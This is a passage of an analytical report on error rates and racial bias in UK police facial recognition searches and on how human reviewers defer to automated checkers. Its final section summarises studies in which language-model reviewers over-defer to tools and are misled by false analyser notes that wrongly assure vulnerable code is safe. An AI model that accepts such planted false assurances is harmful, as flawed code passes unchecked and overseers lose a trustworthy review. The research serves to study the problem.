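Results from live cameras illustrate both the formula and its limits. Computer Weekly reports that an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's software found one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. The laboratory also reported a rate of one in 60,000, which is what the formula gives for a list of 1,000. In use by the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, according to POST, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%, or about one in 330,000. That rate is much lower than one in 6,000, although POST does not say how long the watchlists were.

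### The test of the police face search

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the Cognitec test in detail. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets), taken indoors and outdoors with cameras and phones. It added them to about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in the database and 3,914 for people who did not.

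Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. But it would also have returned the wrong people in the other 3,914 searches, which were for people not in the database. The laboratory therefore measured both kinds of error at several thresholds. Below, a correct match means that the right person was among the top two candidates, and a false positive means that a search for someone not in the database returned at least one candidate.

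| Threshold | Correct: Asian | Correct: White | Correct: Black | False positive: Asian | False positive: White | False positive: Black | False positive: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
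| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the software found nearly everyone who was in the database, but false positives were far more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. At 0.9, the false positives disappeared, but the software now missed 2% of Asian people, 9% of white people and 13% of Black people, differences the laboratory found statistically significant.

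These two disparities harm different people. In this kind of search, a false positive harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the unknown person in the picture. It does nothing to the unknown person. A miss mostly harms the victim of the crime, or the family of a missing person the police are trying to identify.

The fault also differs between Black men and Black women. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9, the software missed 17% of Black men and 10% of Black women, although that difference could be due to chance. Black men seem to get lower scores even when the match is correct, so a threshold high enough to protect Black women from false matches misses many correct matches of Black men.

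The results were much better at a threshold of 0.85. The overall false positive rate was 0.2%, the differences in this rate between groups were not statistically significant, and the software still found 97.4% of the people in the database.

A threshold that produced no false positives in the test may still produce some in use. If 3,914 independent searches produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%, which the formula converts to 8% for a database of 19 million photographs. The searches were not independent, because they came from only about 400 people. If we count people instead of searches, the limit rises to about 0.75%, and the formula gives 55%. These are upper limits, not estimates, but they are a reason to test a threshold on a database as large as those police use.

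The makeup of the database also matters, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search picture. The test database held equal numbers from each group, but in the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, 69% of those arrested were white men and 1% were Black women. If the 19 million photographs have a similar mix, they include more than 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test database did, and about six times as many of Black women. False positives would become more common for everyone, but the gap between groups might be narrower than the test suggests. The laboratory also found that the mix of people the police search for can affect who ends up on candidate lists more than the software's bias does.

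### One threshold or several

The laboratory's figures can support an argument for a different threshold for each group. Suppose that 5% of searches are for people who are in the database. With a single threshold of 0.8 and the error rates from the test, about 98% of the searches for white women that return a candidate would be for someone in the database, compared with about 35% for Black women. The same score therefore corresponds to very different probabilities for the two groups, and an operator who applied the cost rule to those probabilities would set a different score threshold for each.

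For example, she could use 0.75 for white people, 0.8 for Asian women and Black men, and 0.85 for Asian men and Black women. The table compares these thresholds with a single one and shows the lowest and highest rates among the six groups in the laboratory's results.

| Setting | Correct matches | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for everyone | 98.6% to 99.6% | 0.0% to 9.9% |
| 0.85 for everyone | 95.3% to 99.6% | 0.0% to 1.2% |
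| 0.90 for everyone | 83.0% to 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 98.0% to 99.6% | 0.4% to 3.2% |

Separate thresholds for each group come closest to giving the groups equal rates of correct matches while keeping false positives low. But they do only modestly better than a threshold of 0.85 for everyone, and they would probably do less well on new faces because they are fitted to the test results.

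The legal objection is that the police would be treating people differently because of their race. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 calls less favourable treatment because of race direct discrimination, and a good purpose does not excuse it. A white man whose photograph came up with a score of 0.76 could argue that the search would have left him out if he had been Black. A single threshold that harms one group more may instead be indirect discrimination, which the police can defend by showing that the threshold is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law may therefore make a single threshold easier to defend than separate ones, even when separate thresholds would give more equal results. In the United States, federal law has banned different cut-off scores by race in employment tests since 1991, but the ban does not cover police searches.

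Separate thresholds would also be difficult to use in practice. Someone would have to decide the race and gender of an unknown person from a blurred still, and a mistake would apply the wrong threshold. The police could instead use the ethnicity on each custody record, which would also fit the harm better, because the people at risk from a false positive are the ones in the database. But the laboratory reported no separate results for people of mixed heritage. Age matters too, since false positives at 0.8 were much more common among people under 42. Dividing six groups into four age bands would require 24 thresholds, each based on about 16 of the laboratory's volunteers.

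### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that after police chiefs learned of the bias, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the differences between groups. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change.

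Accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey, working from police documents, report that chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the council reversed the threshold increase the next month. The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, covered the episode in a November 2026 report. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises that report, the council told chief constables of the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. The inspectorate's dates are probably more reliable for the change itself, and September may be when chiefs first heard about the bias. On either account, the higher threshold lasted only weeks.

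The police documents acknowledge that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but add that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, told DESIblitz that the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public. The Home Office again points to its human checks, which would reduce the harm from a false positive if officers carry them out. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, an announcement by the inspectorate HMICFRS, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that a match needs corroboration.

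Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says that the police should not keep using the software at "biased settings". The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

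The fall from 56% to 14% could support either side. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, it means roughly 10,500 fewer searches with a result each month. If police images scored like the laboratory's, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would lose only about one correct match in 14, but police lost three quarters of their results. Perhaps most of the lost results were false matches, which would support the higher threshold. Or stills from security cameras may score so much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs that the higher threshold discarded many correct matches, which would support the police.

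Forces could have recorded which matches turned out to be right, but inspectors found that they often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the searches, Biometric Update reports. The harm is also uncertain. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. POST links this type of search to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

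The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the overall rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and higher at lower thresholds, so police probably use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

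### The replacement algorithm

The Idemia software did much better than Cognitec's on the same photographs. Scores for different people never exceeded 3,051, and scores for the same person never fell below 3,981. With any threshold between those values, the software made no mistakes in the 7,427 searches, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

This gap may shrink in real use, because a larger database will contain closer lookalikes and poor images will lower the scores of correct matches. The closer lookalikes may be manageable. In the test, raising the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343 cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1%. If the rate kept falling tenfold about every 480 points, at 3,500 it would be about 0.004% with 180,000 photographs and 0.4% with 19 million. The effect of poor images is harder to assess, because the laboratory's pictures were mostly sharp and well framed.

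Updating the existing software might also have helped. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version in the police database dates from 2020. Cognitec says later versions are more accurate and significantly less biased. In NIST's tests, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with a 2024 version.

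The Home Office had planned to test the Idemia software in operation in early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* describes replacing Cognitec's software as still a plan. Big Brother Watch, summarizing the November inspection report, says police were still using the old software. The inspectorate wants a national facial recognition system in place by December 2027.

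The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the laboratory's evidence will inform the initial settings, and that the police may later consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complained of too few leads and the threshold fell to 2,010, the test results with 180,000 photographs suggest that the false positive rate would be 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The laboratory did not find that difference statistically significant, but it did find a significant difference between age groups, with false positives less common among people aged 42 and over.

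## How human reviewers respond to a confident checker

The Home Office defends the police face search by pointing to the officers who check each match. The protection this gives depends on how often officers reject the software's wrong matches. Reviewers can trust a checker too much or too little. In many experiments, people repeated a machine's wrong verdict after seeing it, and in others they ignored good advice.

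### How many errors survive a review

A checker's error survives if the reviewer makes the same one:

chance that both err = P(checker errs) × P(reviewer errs, given that the checker erred).

Suppose a checker is wrong on 10% of items. If the reviewer also errs on 10%, and her mistakes are independent of the checker's, both are wrong on about 1% of items. If she follows half of the checker's errors, both are wrong on about 5%. Testing her without the checker's verdicts would not show whether she tends to follow its errors.

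A reviewer can also overturn correct verdicts. The independent reviewer overturns 10% of the checker's correct verdicts, which adds errors on 9% of all items. If she always has the last word, 10% of the final decisions are wrong, the same as without review. If the reviewer who follows half of the checker's errors overturns only 2% of its correct verdicts, 5% + 1.8% = 6.8% of her final decisions are wrong. Some deference is therefore sensible when the checker is usually right, but it does harm on the items where the checker is wrong.

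For flags, the second factor in the formula is the wrongful uphold rate, the share of false positives that reviewers confirm:

*u* = false positives upheld / all false positives.

This differs from the share of upheld flags that are wrong, which also depends on the checker's precision. The platform in the first section's example had 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. If reviewers uphold all the correct flags, the results are:

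| Wrongful uphold rate | Wrong flags upheld | Share of upheld flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 17% |
| 10% | 999 | 51% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 84% |

A team that rejects nine out of ten wrong flags sounds careful, yet slightly more than half of the flags it upholds are mistakes.

A second human check adds less than it seems to if the second person knows what the first decided. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a procedure in which a trained operator looks at the candidates and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it along with the other evidence. If each of them, working alone, would accept 20% of false candidates, and their mistakes were independent, 4% would get through both checks. But if knowing the operator's decision led the officer to accept 80% of the false candidates the operator had confirmed, 16% would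 get through.

### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the students had gauges that showed the true state of the aircraft. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without a computer. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

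This bias matters when reviewers could have found what the checker missed, since a reviewer who sees only flagged items can't correct an omission. A moderator who reads a whole conversation with one comment highlighted may skim the rest. A detective whose face search returns no candidate may conclude that the suspect is not in the database. Yet at the strictest threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software missed 13% of the Black people who were in the database.

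### Why people follow a wrong verdict

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews three proposed causes of over-reliance on automation. People save effort by accepting the machine's answer instead of working out their own. They also believe that the machine analyses the problem better than they can, and they feel less responsible for a decision they share with it. Time pressure could strengthen all three.

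Experimental evidence supports the point about responsibility. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission. Skitka and colleagues attributed omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions partly to failing to take in contrary information and partly to believing that the machine's judgement was superior.

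In *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned a correct initial judgement after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make experts move further towards the wrong estimate when it happened.

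Saving effort can't fully explain why people accept a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara gave 410 people subjective text-labelling tasks, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster but made them more confident, and people adopted the suggestions often enough to significantly change the distribution of labels.

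### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is one of the clearest tests with professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. The researchers chose a rating to show next to each image and presented it as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

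| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. If a real system were wrong on 10% of mammograms and these rates carried over, then by the first formula the system and the reader would both err on 8.0% of images with an inexperienced reader and 5.5% with a very experienced one.

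Automation bias doesn't explain all of those errors. Radiologists gave the wrong rating about one time in five even when the suggestion was right, and a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong category. To measure the suggestion's effect, an operator needs to know how often reviewers would misjudge the same items without it. If they uphold 50% of false positives when they see the checker's verdict and 20% of the same items when they don't, seeing the verdict accounts for 30 percentage points. An error rate of 30% is also unusual for a medical product, although a checker with a poor matching bank would be wrong more often.

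### Errors that remain after the checker has gone

People can also learn a checker's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images of tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Those advised by an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image made that error more often than volunteers who worked alone, and they kept making it after the advice stopped.

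The volunteers weren't doctors and had no earlier training in the task, so the effect may be weaker in people who already know it. New moderators are more like the volunteers because they also lack experience. If a bank contains a harmless police cartoon and a trainee sees the system treat it as extremist propaganda every day, she may conclude that the rule prohibits such cartoons. She would then condemn a similar cartoon that the bank had never matched. If an operator asked her to relabel the exemplar set without showing her the scores, she would repeat some of the old errors because she had already learned from those scores.

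### Faces with a verdict already attached

In a face search, the reviewer compares two pictures after the software has proposed that they show the same person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied this situation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* by asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier verdict on each pair, "same" or "different", which they believed came from a computer or a person. Others saw no verdict.

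The verdicts moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. The volunteers got no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, which suggests that they kept looking at the faces. The verdicts instead changed their threshold for how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

An invented example shows how this affects the wrongful uphold rate. Suppose a reviewer's impression of similarity averages +1 for pairs of the same person and −1 for pairs of different people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She normally says "match" when her impression is above 0.

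| What she sees first | Her cut-off | Different people she calls a match | Same person she calls different |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| "Same" | −0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| "Different" | +0.5 | 7% | 31% |

When face-matching software labels a pair "same", a reviewer misses fewer true matches but accepts about twice as many false ones. A face search passes on only pairs that the software rates as similar, so every pair she reviews effectively arrives labelled "same".

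Volunteers in the experiment said they trusted computers more than people to identify faces, but a verdict swayed them just as much when they thought a person had made it. In the police procedure, an operator's confirmation may therefore influence the investigating officer as strongly as the software influenced the operator.

### Showing the reviewer how confident the checker is

A confidence score can show a reviewer when to doubt the checker, but it may not make her decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. Participants adjusted their trust to the model's confidence, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants had too little knowledge that the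 model lacked. In Kong and colleagues' theory, this is the case where the AI's evidence already includes the reviewer's, so she has nothing to add.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* that when an AI's confidence scores did not match its accuracy, people relied on it at the wrong moments and had trouble noticing the mismatch. Telling participants about the mismatch helped them notice it, but they then trusted the AI so little that their decisions did not improve. In a later experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the same group found that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped using the AI. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was correct weakened the effect.

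Feedback of that kind is rare in moderation and policing, where nobody may ever establish the right answer. A reviewer who reads a match score as the certainty that an image breaks the rule will be most confident about exact copies of an image that was banked by mistake, even though she should doubt those matches most.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave human raters an AI assistant for checking facts in a model's answers (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found.

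### Experiments close to content moderation

Professional moderators may take less notice of a machine than volunteers do. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) gave working moderators explanations of why a post might be hateful. Generic explanations had no effect on the moderators' speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations that marked the relevant parts of the post reduced decision time by 7.4%. The experiment was about speed, and a faster moderator could be agreeing more readily with a wrong flag. Calabrese and colleagues noted that little published research uses real moderators, so most of the evidence comes from people recruited online.

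In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the model also scored significantly higher when it was tested against labels people had given with its help than against labels people had given alone. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 posts correctly, and annotators who see its verdicts accept all 80 correct ones and ten of the 20 errors. Tested against their labels, the model would appear to judge 90 posts correctly, even though it has not changed. The same inflation occurs when a platform reports the share of flags its reviewers uphold as the checker's precision.

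### What inspectors found in police forces

The most recent evidence from working reviewers is *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, which HMICFRS published in November 2026. Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces in March and April that year. According to Biometric Update, two forces each made over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, and several made fewer than 1,000.

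Police guidance treats a facial recognition match as intelligence, a lead that officers must confirm through other inquiries, and not as evidence of who someone is, but some investigators did not know this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' view that experienced investigators generally understood the software's limits, while less experienced ones often understood them less well. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases their heavy reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action".

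Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search. This raises the average wrongful uphold rate. Suppose inexperienced investigators accept 40% of false matches and experienced ones 10%. The average would be 25% if each group handled half of the searches, but 31% if the inexperienced group handled 70% of them. The pattern resembles the one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where the least experienced readers were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. However, the inspectors were describing what investigators understood and did, and had no comparison group working without the software.

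Big Brother Watch interprets the report more harshly. It says that some officers treated the software's scores as entirely accurate, and that because forces do not record how they use the searches, someone could become a suspect without any record of why. If a force does not record which matches were false and what officers did about them, nobody can calculate its wrongful uphold rate. The inspectors' "small number of cases" therefore includes only the cases they came across, and the actual rate could be low or high.

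### The Home Office survey

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection, with responses from 779 people, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirements for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports, apparently from the same survey, that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

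The low response rate makes these figures hard to generalise. If 779 people are 13% of the total, about 6,000 users were eligible, and the third of respondents who were wrong or unsure about the rule comes to about 260 people. The share of all users who were wrong or unsure could then be anywhere from 4%, if everyone who did not answer knew the rule, to 91%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range would require some information about who chose to reply. Officers interested in the technology may have been keener to answer, in which case the true figure is probably higher than a third.

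The survey also covered people with access to the database, who may not include an investigator who asks an operator to run a search and then decides whether to arrest someone. Training and guidance are aimed mostly at the operators, so readers may learn little from the answers about the people who make the final decision.

### Photographs that should have gone, and audits that did not happen

Inspectors found that face searches could still use some custody photographs that police should have deleted under the existing rules. An officer cannot detect this fault in the exemplar set by comparing a photograph with the footage, however closely she looks. She needs the photograph's record to see that it should have been deleted.

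The number of such photographs is uncertain. Computer Weekly reports that in February 2022 Lee Freeman, who led on records management for the National Police Chiefs' Council, warned other chief constables about the potentially unlawful retention of an estimated 19 million images. The Home Office's current account gives that as the size of the whole database, so it was probably the number of images whose status was in doubt. Deleting a large number of photographs would eliminate the chance of the people in them becoming false candidates, but it would not greatly reduce false matches overall. Using the simple formula for database size and a false match rate of one in 10 million per comparison, removing a fifth of 19 million photographs lowers the chance of a false candidate from 85% to 78%.

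Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-search records. LBC gives the results, from the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so only 12 demonstrably followed the rule. Even with full compliance, a small force would learn very little. If it makes 1,000 searches a year, it audits ten. If officers acted on a match without corroborating it in 5% of the force's searches, the chance that the audit would include none of those cases is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A force with 25,000 searches would audit 250 and almost certainly find some, provided that its auditor checks what investigators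 did after the search as well as whether the search was lawful.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, found similar unevenness in audits of five police forces. According to its *Facial recognition in policing*, the forces generally had a documented legal basis for their searches but varied in how well they complied with data protection law. The audits covered data handling and didn't measure how well officers judge a match.

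### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the face search had matched his custody photograph with footage of the burglar. Choudhury offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but police held him for nearly ten hours.

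The force denies that Choudhury's arrest was unlawful. It says the arrest rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that he matched the man in the footage, after the software had proposed him. So officers checked the match and upheld it. By Choudhury's account, the check should have been easy, because the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the pictures. He believes whoever ordered the arrest saw only a brown man with curly hair. The force denies racial profiling.

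A visual check is the least independent check available, because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the suspect. In a database of 19 million photographs, the best match for someone who is not in it may be a close lookalike, so an officer who finds the two faces similar has learned little. Choudhury's whereabouts on the day of the burglary, by contrast, did not depend on the match.

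Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him before, in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the picture. The second arrest produced another photograph, so a future search could wrongly match either one. Thames Valley Police conceded to Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to his arrest. The officer who handled his complaint still saw no need to raise it for wider learning, because a review of the technology was already under way. Wilding and Booth add that South Wales Police had recently paid damages to a Black man after wrongly arresting him following a face search and holding him for 13 hours.

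The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. These cases show that human checks sometimes fail, but not how often, because nobody has counted the false matches that officers rejected and some wrongful arrests never become public.

### People who trust the machine too little

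*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people can also trust an algorithm too little. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

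*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in the public sector and did not find it. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, they ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. In each experiment, people made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They were given a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the prediction.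 They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents who claimed childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert.

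This null result means only that a wrong prediction was no more persuasive when it came from a machine. It does not show how persuasive the prediction was. Howard and colleagues also found no difference between computer and human verdicts, and in their experiment both kinds shifted people's judgments considerably. For someone who runs a checker, the practical problem is that reviewers repeat its errors, whether or not they would have repeated a colleague's errors just as often. The stereotype result is more worrying for a face search that produces more false matches for some groups, because an officer may be more willing to believe those false matches.

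### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The losses were in tasks that required people to make a decision, as reviewing does.

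The average conceals a difference that depends on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Two of the experiments show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
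| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews could not tell when the AI was wrong. Their 69% accuracy with the AI's help would result, for instance, if they corrected a quarter of its errors and overturned about 15% of its correct verdicts. In the bird task, people knew enough to keep the AI's correct answers and reject many of its wrong ones.

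The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have become much more accurate since, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews. That does not by itself justify removing reviewers from those tasks, because an average over all items is a poor measure of the faults that come from bad exemplars. A moderator who recognises a joke about the police may be worse than the software at comparing images but much better at seeing that a banked image is harmless.

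### What tips a reviewer towards deference or distrust

Differences in conditions partly explain why the findings conflict. Reviewers resist wrong verdicts best when they have skill or information that the checker lacks. This fits the results for the very experienced radiologists, the experienced police investigators and the bird experiment. It also explains why a confidence score did not help people predict incomes. However, skilled reviewers can also discount good advice, as the experts in Logg and colleagues' study did.

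A reviewer's response also depends on whether they have seen the checker make mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions, and the radiologists went on to follow wrong ones, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against a model after seeing its mistakes. Reviewers seldom see a very accurate checker make a mistake. Of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live camera alerts in 2024–25, ten were wrong, or about one in 208. At that rate, an officer who handled ten alerts a month would see a wrong one roughly every 21 months.

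An inaccurate checker creates the reverse problem, in which reviewers reject correct flags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In the first section's example, about 9% of the flags were correct. Reviewing flags is a different task, but if reviewers overlooked the correct ones at a rate close to 16%, they would reject about 150 of the 950 correct flags. The same team might defer too much on a queue where nearly every flag is right.

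The effort of disagreeing probably matters too, though experiments seldom vary it. If a moderator can uphold a flag with one click but must write a justification to reject it, doubtful flags will tend to stand. Meta's reviewers upheld the removal of the Colombian police cartoon on appeal even though they did not rely on the bank's reason for it. Skitka and colleagues' result suggests that people check more carefully when they must answer for their accuracy. A reviewer judged only on the number of flags she processes has a reason to agree with the checker.

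## How language-model reviewers treat a tool's findings

A language model can also do the reviewer's job. Software teams already use models this way to look for security flaws. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, lists suspicious lines. A language model then reads the code and the list and decides which flaws are real. A platform could likewise give a model a flagged post and the matching software's result and ask for a verdict.

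The tool's finding is part of the model's prompt, so it can shift the verdict much as the labels on worked examples can. The model's verdict depends on the finding just as a person's does, but the reasons for following a wrong finding must differ, because a model doesn't get tired or share blame with a machine.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) describes an extreme case of deference. A model had to sort scientific papers into 40 classes and could consult a trained classifier. A separate call to the classifier returned a score meant to show when its label was likely to be wrong. The model's answers matched the classifier's at least 97.6% of the time, and in 83% of cases it made only one call, so it used the label without getting the score. Some deference was sensible, because the model was much less accurate on its own, and the prompt told it to consult the tool. The models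 tested were small, but agreement rose from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion.

### An experiment with true and false notes

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models detect an analyser's errors and whether the direction of the error matters. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pairing a function that had a security flaw with the version developers had repaired. Their own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, such as reading from an array, and noted which safety conditions held there and which the function did not guarantee.

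The models audited the functions under six conditions that differed only in the notes: no notes, all the true notes, true notes about the code that the repair touched, true notes about other code, a false assurance, or a false alarm. A false assurance listed a vulnerable function's missing check as present. For example, one cited line 12 as the check that a number was not negative, although line 12 only returned an error code. A false alarm listed a check as missing from a repaired function. A model could refute both kinds of false note by reading the function.

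Across eleven model configurations from four vendors, Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits. Showing all the true notes changed accuracy by only +0.02, or two percentage points, which could be chance. To measure the effect of false notes, they compared them with true notes about the same operations. The first four configurations gave these results:

| Model | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurance | Repaired code cleared, true notes | Repaired code cleared, false alarm |
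|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
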